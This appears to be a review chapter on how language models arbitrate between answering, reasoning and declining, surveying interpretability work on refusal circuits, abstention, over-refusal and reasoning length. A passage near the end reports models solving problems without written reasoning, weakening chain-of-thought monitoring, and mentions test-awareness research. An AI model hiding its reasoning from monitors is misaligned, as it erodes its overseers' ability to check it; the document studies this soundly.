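A language model can answer a question immediately, write out some reasoning first, or decline to answer. This is a choice between kinds of response, rather than between competing answers as when memory conflicts with a document. Models with similar knowledge can differ greatly in how they respond. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave responses that matched the facts 38.8% of the time. Llama fabricated 30.0% of its responses and declined to answer about 31% of the time, while Gemma fabricated 58.7% and declined under 3% of the time.

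### Declining by default

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced what makes Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, answer or decline a question about a person. The researchers built a substitute for the model in which 30 million features, many of them interpretable, replace the feed-forward networks. They used it to draw attribution graphs, which map how features raise or lower one another's activity on a given prompt. Because these graphs describe the substitute, the researchers tested the graphs' predictions by changing activations in the original model.

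One prompt was a question about the sport played by Michael Batkin, a name the model doesn't recognise. Without chat formatting, the model's answer was a guess, pickleball. In a chat, its response was an apology that it could find no record of him. Features related to sport favoured naming one, but a group of "can't answer" features had a stronger effect. Features that respond to almost any chat prompt activate this group, so declining seems to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names increase the group's activation further.

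When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers inhibit the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball". To test this, the researchers switched on the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, and the model answered with a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Weakening the same features in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced responses such as "Underspecified".

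The circuit can misfire if a name is familiar but the model doesn't know the answer. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Several of the known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers inhibited them strongly enough, the model declined instead. Without any intervention, it also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study.

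The table illustrates the mechanism with invented numbers. The push to decline starts at 3, and full familiarity can reduce it by up to 4, but not below zero.

| Person | Push to answer | Familiarity | Push to decline | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | 2 | 0 | 3 | Declines |
| Karpathy | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | Guesses |
| Jordan | 5 | 1 | 0 | Answers correctly |

The push to answer is the same for Batkin and Karpathy, so familiarity alone changes the outcome and is a good candidate for an arbitration variable. One could object that familiarity only sets the strength of the proposal to decline. The circuit would then be an ordinary contest of strength between two proposals, with an extra input to one of them.

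The experiments also leave much of the behaviour unexplained. Activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the Jordan question, and most of the effects required changes much larger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, across all the behaviours in the paper. Even for those prompts, the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

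### Familiarity at its natural strength

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al.) had already found features that distinguish known from unknown people, films, cities and songs. The features came from existing sparse autoencoders built for a base model, which has learned to predict text but not to act as an assistant. They still affected whether the chat version declined to answer, which suggests that chat training reused a mechanism the base model already had.

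In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) retested two of those features in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Steering with the unknown-entity feature still raised the share of questions the model declined from 33% to 79%, but it pushed the feature far beyond any value it took on ordinary questions. When they set the feature to a high but natural value at the end of the name, the share rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could have been chance.

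They then paired questions about known and unknown subjects and swapped the feature's value between them. Giving the known subject the unknown subject's value reproduced only 12% of the normal difference in declining, and the reverse swap removed 7% of it. The figures for the known-entity feature were 5% and 20%. None of the four effects was clearly different from zero.

In another test, Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when questions used a subject's common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", than when they used a rare one, such as "BFP4F". Copying all the activations at the end of the common name into the prompt with the rare name recovered nearly all of the difference. Copying only the known-entity feature recovered none of it, so the information that helped was in the activations at that point but not in this feature.

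Che and Li's results don't refute the familiar-name circuit, because they studied single features in a different model, whereas Lindsey and colleagues changed groups of features in Claude. But the results make the large interventions in Claude harder to interpret, because a strong enough intervention might make a model decline through a mechanism it rarely uses otherwise.

### A correction that comes too late

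A familiar name in a question is a poor guide to whether the question has an answer. For example, nobody can say what a famous athlete will do in ten years. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions with no definite answer, questions about passages that didn't contain the answer, and multi-step questions with a supporting document missing.

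The margin for each question is the highest logit among words that could begin an answer minus the highest among words that could begin a refusal. If "The" scores 9 and "Unfortunately" scores 7, the margin is +2 and the model leans towards answering. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time. On average, 27% of the unanswerable questions had a positive margin, with a range from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst.

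The researchers then looked for the attention heads and feed-forward networks that most affected the margin. These made up about 5% of the components in a typical model. Those that favoured answering tended to come earlier in the network than those that favoured declining. Even on questions the model declined, the margin moved towards answering until about 80% of the way through the network, then fell sharply. When this late shift towards declining was too weak, the model made up an answer.

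This differs from the account of Claude, in which declining is the default until something inhibits it. The models and questions were different, so both accounts could be right. The two sets of components also don't work purely against each other. Removing the components that favoured declining led to more answers, as expected, but so did removing the components that favoured answering.

Strengthening the components that favoured declining reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it also increased refusals of answerable questions from 32.0% to 41.5%.

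A small classifier that read each component's contribution separately made decisions that were 12.2 points more accurate than those based on the model's own margin, and it wrongly declined only 12.7% of answerable questions. The components evidently carried useful information that the model lost by adding them together. A much simpler classifier, which gives each measurement a fixed weight, gained 10.6 points, so most of the improvement did not require weights that change with the question. *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* describes a similar gap in Llama 3.1 8B, which represents whether a question has an answer separately from its tendency to decline.

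### Harmful requests

Models also decline requests they could easily fulfil, because the result might cause harm. Claude 3.5 Haiku would write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but refused to write one for cleaning with both, because mixing them produces a toxic gas.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that models use two different directions to represent how harmful a request is and whether to refuse it. Changing the representation of harm could make a model treat a harmless request as harmful, but inducing a refusal usually did not change whether the model treated the request as harmful. A post with the same title adds that a model may refuse a request it judges harmless.

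*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) concludes that refusal depends on a specific representation of harm and not on the model's broader moral understanding, although the causal test covered only one model. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, found that refusals of harmful requests look alike inside the model whatever the task, while refusals of safe requests vary from task to task. Mistaken refusals may therefore have a different origin, rather than simply resulting from a single threshold set too low.

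Perceived harm is easier than familiarity to separate from the strength of an answer, because a model can be able to answer a question and still be likely to refuse. But a strong harm signal may work by adding to the score for refusing, and the outcome would then again depend on a sum.

### Learning when to reason

Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, which gives them more steps of computation and lets them check their work. Developers usually train a base model to do this, either by reinforcement learning on its own attempts or by having it imitate another model's written solutions. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked whether this training teaches a model new ways of reasoning or only when to use the ones it already has.

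Researchers compared nine reasoning models with their base models on mathematics problems. They used small sparse autoencoders to sort each reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. They then trained one steering vector for each kind of step, to make the base model produce that kind of step.

The combined system works one token at a time. The base model and the reasoning model each predict the next token, and if they agree, the system outputs it. If they disagree, the system uses the reasoning model's activations to identify which kind of step is due, steers the base model with the matching vector, and outputs the token the base model then predicts.

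In one pair, the base model solved 51.9% of a set of school-level problems, the reasoning model 74.7% and the combined system 68.1%, which recovered 71% of the gap in accuracy between the two models. The average recovery was about 76% for models trained purely by reinforcement learning, with steering on only about 5% to 12% of tokens, and about 11% for models that had learned from written demonstrations.

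Both the timing and the kind of step mattered. In two of the pairs trained by reinforcement learning, the full system recovered about 77% of the gap on two sets of problems. Choosing the kind of step at random reduced this to 20–28%. Steering at random moments made the smaller model slightly worse than its base model, though the larger one still recovered 28% of the gap.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while imitation also changes the abilities themselves. Their design resembles the metacontroller that Kobayashi and colleagues added to a frozen network, since in both a learned signal selects among skills the base model already has.

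The combined system gets a lot of help from the reasoning model, however, which runs alongside it throughout and reveals every point where the base model would have continued differently. The vectors and their strengths also come from training on the reasoning model's word choices. The researchers reply that so few vectors, used so rarely, could not contain the answers. That is a good reason to doubt that the system copies solutions, but it doesn't show how much the base model could do without a stronger model pointing out the right moments. "When" here refers to steps within a written solution. The experiment did not test what makes a model start reasoning instead of answering at once.

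### How much reasoning is worthwhile?

Users and developers can often set how much a model reasons. The OpenAI paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, for example, compares results across several levels of "reasoning effort". At any one level, a model can still write a longer solution to one problem than to another.

One way to train a model to decide when to reason first is to reward correct answers and subtract a small penalty for every token of reasoning. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and each thousand tokens deducts 0.02. On an easy problem, 3,000 tokens of reasoning might raise the chance of a correct answer from 95% to 97%. That adds 0.02 points on average but deducts 0.06, so training favours answering at once. On a harder problem, the same reasoning might raise the chance from 30% to 80%, adding 0.5 points on average, which far exceeds the penalty.

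The comparison is the same as in the cost–benefit rule for planning, but it happens during training. Afterwards, the model has to predict from the prompt whether reasoning will help, much as the Sokoban agent learned to pace without necessarily making that comparison each time. It may rely on real signs of difficulty or on surface cues, such as formal notation, that accompanied hard problems in training.

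Stakes are another difference between people and language models. People planned more in the spaceship task when the points were worth five times as much. If a correct answer to the easy problem earned 5 points, reasoning would gain 0.10 points, enough to make it worthwhile. But if training gives 1 point for every correct answer, it doesn't reward the model for reasoning more when the stakes are higher. Any tendency to reason longer when a user says a question is important would have to come from something else.

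Some products use a separate component to make the choice. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it included a router to choose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. The company said the router based its choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". It also said it trained the router on signals such as measured correctness and when users switched models.

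This router is an arbitrator in the full sense because it chooses between complete controllers, unlike a router that chooses between the experts in a mixture-of-experts layer. Either model could answer alone, and the router picks one before it runs, which saves the computation the other would need. The router is designed to use both an estimate of difficulty and a surface cue, a request to think hard, which can accompany an easy question.

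It is less clear what sets the amount of reasoning inside a single model. More reasoning does not always help. Venhoff and colleagues cite one study that found an optimal length of reasoning for DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and others in which longer reasoning reduced accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues cite evaluations in which extended reasoning did not reliably stop models from answering unanswerable questions. So models sometimes keep reasoning after it stops helping, but these findings don't show what cue models use to stop.

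A behavioural experiment could separate the possibilities by giving a model an easy problem in the style of a mathematics olympiad and a hard one in everyday language, each with and without a statement that the answer is worth five times as much. If the length of the model's reasoning depended on a problem's style rather than its difficulty, the model would be relying on surface cues. If it reasoned longer for higher stakes only where reasoning improved accuracy, it would be behaving like the people in the spaceship task.

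### Reasoning without visible text

Such an experiment measures only the reasoning that a model writes down, but models can also reason within the computation that produces a single token. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered "Austin" without writing any intermediate step, but features for Texas were active as it computed the answer. When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the answer became "Sacramento". The two-step inference through Texas and a more direct association between Dallas and Austin both supported the original answer.

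The model also sometimes planned ahead. Before writing the second line of a rhyming couplet, it activated features for words that could end the line, and changing those features changed the ending. The researchers found this in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, either the model did not plan ahead or the method missed the plan.

By late 2026, models could solve much harder problems without writing out their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the difficulty of mathematics problems by how long they would take a strong competition student. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems of about 40 minutes without written working, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties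 that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better text prediction by the base model, measured as lower perplexity, to better reasoning without written steps. Some changes in architecture also help. The ability to reason this way should therefore keep growing as base models improve, even if developers don't train for it.

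Models may also write out less reasoning as a result. Suppose a model's success rate on the harder problem when answering directly rises from 30% to 78%. Written reasoning that brings it to 80% then gains 0.02 points, less than the 0.06 penalty for writing it, so training would favour answering directly. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, and that this was not intentional. A change in the balance between the gain and the penalty could explain this, although OpenAI's statement doesn't give a cause.

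An immediate answer could therefore come from a stored association, a guess or several steps of hidden inference. Researchers can no longer tell which of these a model used from the fact that it wrote no reasoning, and a router's log records only which model received the question.

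## How could interpretability prove that a network arbitrates?

To show that a network arbitrates, a researcher must rule out the possibility that the stronger controller simply wins. Outputs alone are rarely enough to do this, but a researcher with access to the network's activations can apply four tests.

The network should compute the two candidate outputs separately, so that removing either one leaves the other intact. Otherwise it may be running a single process that revises its output, with nothing to arbitrate between.

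Some variable should also predict the winner better than the candidates' strengths do. If strength alone predicts every outcome, arbitration isn't needed to explain the results. The most useful cases are those in which the candidates are equally strong but the winner varies.

If a variable arbitrates between two candidates, changing it should flip the winner and leave both candidates as they were. The researcher has to intervene on the variable because it can predict the winner just by accompanying the real cause. The candidates have to stay unchanged because an intervention can also flip the winner by weakening one of them, which shows only that the weakened candidate mattered.

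Finally, the result should hold on new tasks without a new search. A search through thousands of components for one that flips an answer will probably find one, but that component may work only for those prompts. If the result fails this test, the claim should be limited to the original task. Arbitration would still be possible, since a network could have several narrow arbitrators.

| Case | Separate candidates | Variable beyond strength | Flip with candidates intact | New tasks |
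|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monkeys choosing by picture or by side | Inferred from a fitted model | Doubtful: the best measure is close to signal strength | No: amygdala lesions also weakened responses to value | Two similar tasks |
| Router in a mixture-of-experts layer | Partly: experts compute separately but don't propose words | Yes: the router's scores | Yes, within the layer | Yes: the router scores every token |
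| Sokoban agent | No: rival routes belong to one planner | None found | No: steering changed the plan itself | Same game only |
| Vision-language model shown a blue banana | Partly: probes read the colour in the image, but nobody isolated the remembered one | No: the proposed measure almost defines success | No: patching removed the unusual colour | Ten models, one kind of question |

Only the router passes the two middle tests, and engineers built it to work that way. In the other three cases, a contest of strength could still explain the experimental results.

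### Readable but unused

A probe can detect information that the network does not use. Ye and colleagues, for example, predicted a router's choices from the part of the vector that the router cannot read. In a network with no router to inspect, researchers could easily have mistaken that information for the cause of the choices.

A component's apparent meaning can also be misleading. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether a statement is true. They picked out components whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true", "lie" and "wrong", then measured how much each contributed to the verdict. One or two neurons per model accounted for more than half of the verdict. Some of the other components had no effect, and some pushed against the correct verdict.

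One way to tell whether a network uses a piece of information may be to check which downstream components read it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a preliminary finding that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour.

### When other components compensate

Removing a component can make others compensate, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they removed one attention layer from a language model, another layer made up for part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reported the same effect in many later layers of different models, though it was imperfect and noisy. The damage after a removal can therefore be smaller than the component's normal contribution.

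*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes three attention heads in GPT-2 small that help the model complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model favors "Mary" over "John" by 2.57 logits. Removing all three heads changes this lead by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backup heads as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the heads' individual effects would suggest.

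A backup head that does nothing until the main heads fail can look irrelevant in the intact model. Gong and colleagues therefore measured the effect of removing each head both with the main heads present and without them, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. This ranking placed a true backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

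Such a takeover resembles what happens in rats when damage to the prelimbic cortex leaves habit in control, and in both cases it is tempting to infer that something reassigned control. Ahmad and colleagues propose a simpler explanation, in which the compensating component follows one fixed rule before and after the removal:

contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the signal from an earlier component. λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal no longer distinguishes true statements from false ones, and −1 when the signal supports the opposite verdict. The constant "own" is what the later component contributes when λ is 0, and γ is how strongly that component responds to the signal.

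Suppose "own" is 1 and γ is −3. The component contributes −2 in the intact model, −0.5 when the signal is at half strength and +1 when the signal is gone. A researcher who compared only the intact and damaged models would see the component's contribution change from counting against the verdict to counting for it, as if the model had activated a backup.

Of 81 components the signal could reach, 68 responded to it reliably, and 52 of those had a negative γ. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths, with a median error of 9% of each component's range. Seven of the ten heads the researchers could test in GPT-2 small's name circuit also followed the rule. Gong and colleagues describe the backups in that circuit as dormant until the main heads fail, whereas Ahmad and colleagues argue that the backups' opposition is always active. If the fixed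 rule is right, control can appear to shift between components even though no weight has changed.

### Lesions and patches

A lesion shows what an animal can do without a brain region, often after the rest of the brain has had weeks to adapt. Patching a network tests how a particular piece of information affects a single run, with no time for the network to learn. Silencing neurons with light is also brief, but like a lesion, it removes activity. A closer equivalent of patching would be to give a sated rat's prelimbic cortex the exact activity it had when the rat was hungry, which nobody can do for a whole region.

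Removing neurons and replacing their values can lead to opposite conclusions about whether those neurons matter. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons that affected how a small model answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the correct answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held on new questions. But when Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' values with their values from other capital questions, the lead barely changed.

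The neurons' activity barely changed from one question to the next. The model needed them to answer, but they didn't influence which answer it chose. From a lesion study alone, researchers would probably have concluded that the neurons were part of a system for recalling capitals. To find an arbitration variable, researchers therefore need to test both deleting it and replacing its value with one from a case where the other candidate won.

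Replacing neurons' activity can also give ambiguous results. In another experiment, Yavuz used questions that take two steps, such as one about *The Lion King* whose answer, Scar, depends on first identifying Simba. Replacing the activity of 12 neurons with their activity from a simpler question about the main character changed the answer to "Simba". But "Simba" was also the answer to the simpler question, so the patch may have introduced a stronger proposal rather than changed the weight on an existing one. The patch had a much weaker effect on other questions.

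### Many explanations of one behaviour

The same experiment also shows why it is risky to speak of "the" neurons that decide an answer. Across three models, the 12-neuron patch flipped the model's preference in 28 cases. In 17 of those cases, patching either of two non-overlapping groups within the 12 was enough to flip it.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined a network small enough to test every possible circuit, meaning every part that might explain the network's behaviour. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, each circuit could be read as a set of logic gates in 535.8 ways.

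Preferring the simplest circuit did not narrow the explanations to one. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, so the problem might be less severe in models that have to use their capacity efficiently, but that is speculation.

Interventions can sometimes distinguish between explanations that fit ordinary behaviour equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a simple example. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces every output, and so does one containing only B. Setting B to 1 while the input is 0 makes the network output 1, but the circuit with only A still outputs 0. Setting A to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only B in the same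 way, so only the circuit with both nodes fits.

In real models, the choice of analysis can matter as much as the choice of model. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, analysed GPT-2 small's name task with 15,840 combinations of defensible settings, 7,561 of which produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. Mahale then converted each circuit into a short statement of its size and main location in the network, as a company might for a regulator. The statements differed in 73% of pairs. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common to late layers. Among circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs still disagreed on location, compared with 38% for random circuits.

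Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) reported more reassuring results from a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They extracted 75 circuits from five models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits looked different, but a core shared by most of them recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model except the smallest. Mahale tested whether this also held for the name task and found that the circuits' functions were almost uncorrelated, so the finding may not extend beyond tasks like copying.

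Proving arbitration doesn't require a unique circuit, however. It requires an intervention for which every reasonable account without an arbitrator predicts the wrong output.

### Shared neurons and selected prompts

If the same neurons carry both a candidate and the variable that sets its weight, a researcher cannot change one without disturbing the other. Many researchers believe that networks routinely represent unrelated features in the same neurons, so they use sparse autoencoders to separate the features.

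Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In preliminary audits of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of the units examined had one main job, and another 7% had two related ones. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the figures depend on how heavily the audits count weak activity. If the hypothesis is right, clean interventions should be easier than researchers have feared, but they would still need to show that a neuron's main job is to set a weight.

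An explanation may also hold only for the prompts that researchers used to find it. *Certified Circuits* (2026) warns that replacing examples with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) suggests one reason: a model may process examples of a single task in different ways. Its method groups examples with similar computations, then looks for a circuit in each group. A model could likewise arbitrate on some prompts and add its proposals together on others, and averaging over all the prompts would hide the difference.

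The choice of prompts matters most for predicting new behaviour. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a response to Goodfire's work, points out that a central reason for studying these networks is to anticipate problems in untested situations.

### Checking the methods on known systems

Researchers can learn how far to trust a method by testing it on a system they already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied common neuroscience methods to a simulation of a classic processor, which engineers understand at every level. They concluded that many of the methods, when used naively, did not produce a meaningful understanding of the processor.

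A lesion experiment on a chip could mislead. Suppose removing one transistor stops a chess program but leaves a text editor running. The transistor might belong to a multiplication circuit that isn't specific to chess but that only the chess program uses.

Makou and colleagues ran a similar check that comes close to arbitration. They trained small transformers to either copy a token from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from memory, depending on a cue. By directly removing components from six trained models, they confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components. Their circuit-finding method then detected the difference.

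This check shows that the method can distinguish two mechanisms, but not that it can find whatever turns the cue into a choice between them. A harder check would be to give analysts a mixture-of-experts model without telling them which numbers are the router's scores, and see whether they find the router. They should also analyse a network that only adds its proposals together, to see how often they wrongly identify an arbitrator using this method.

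### An experiment on documents and memory

Telling a language model to use its own knowledge makes it follow a false document much less often, but it isn't clear how. The instruction could reduce the weight on the document's answer, make the model extract less from the document, or add a fixed amount of support to the remembered answer.

Let D be the support for the document's answer and M the support for the remembered one. If the instruction sets a weight, the document's lead is

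lead = wD − (1 − w)M

If it adds or removes a fixed amount of support, b, the lead is

lead = D − M + b

The researcher would steer the model to raise D by 2 after the model has extracted the document's answer but before it combines the two answers. Suppose w is 0.8 when the prompt favours the document and 0.2 when it favours memory. The table shows how much the lead should change.

| Intervention | Reweighting, told to use the document | Reweighting, told to use memory | Fixed support, either instruction |
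|---|---|---|---|
| Raise D by 2 | +1.6 | +0.4 | +2 |
| Raise M by 2 | −0.4 | −1.6 | −2 |

If the instruction only affects how much the model extracts, the last column should apply again, because the researcher adds the support after extraction. Raising M as well as D helps distinguish reweighting from a general loss of sensitivity, which would shrink both effects, whereas reweighting would shrink one and enlarge the other.

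The researcher would then find the activations that carry the instruction's influence and swap them between the two kinds of prompt. The winner should flip while D and M stay the same. The same swap should also work on new topics and on pictures that contradict memory, without any further search. Steering at several strengths, as Ahmad and colleagues did with their signal, would show whether the effects are roughly proportional to the strength or large changes distort them.

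The hardest part would be finding a point where the model has extracted the document's answer but has not yet combined it with the remembered one. In Llama 3.1 8B, the opposition to a copied word is spread over many attention heads, so there may be no single place where this happens. A sensible first step would be to test the procedure on two small networks, one with a built-in weight and one with a fixed sum, to confirm that it can tell them apart.

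### How close is the field?

Researchers have succeeded in tracing causes inside networks. They have followed Claude's steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin when it is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and they have identified backup attention heads that hide the effect of removing another head. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that the field is finding increasingly simple and rigorously faithful circuits, and that full understanding remains a worthwhile goal. Practical uses of interpretability are also growing. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, cites as an influential example Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises that it is being tested.

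Two leading teams have nevertheless moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar change at Anthropic. The team there historically aimed to decompose networks into interpretable parts and describe how they interact. It now gives more priority to work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

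Lindsey attributes the change partly to urgent demand. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers need to monitor activations directly. They also need to investigate recent incidents of misbehaviour. A monitor only has to detect trouble, and an investigator has to explain a particular act. Neither task requires a proof of arbitration, which would have to show that two candidates stayed intact while their weights changed. The field could therefore become much more useful without settling whether language models arbitrate.

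### What each field lacks

Full access to a network allows experiments that are impossible in animals. Researchers can record every activation and change a single number to see the effect. They can also run the same input again from the same starting state, which can't be done with a monkey because each trial becomes part of its history.

Neuroscientists have normative rules for how an agent should divide control, so they can predict which controller will win before they examine the agent's internal activity. For example, the cost–benefit rule predicts that higher stakes will increase planning only in tasks where planning earns more reward. Interpretability researchers more often start with cases where they already know which controller won, then search the activations for something that differs between those cases. This makes it easy to find a variable that fits them by chance.

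A simple rule for a model given a document would be to follow either the document or its own memory, whichever is more likely to be right. Suppose the model recalls facts correctly for 40% of obscure subjects and 95% of famous ones, and documents of a certain kind are right 80% of the time. The model should then follow the document for obscure subjects and its memory for famous ones. If the documents' accuracy falls to 30%, it should rely on memory for both. Researchers could write down these predictions first, then look for an internal estimate of each source's accuracy and test whether changing an estimate moves the answer in the predicted direction.
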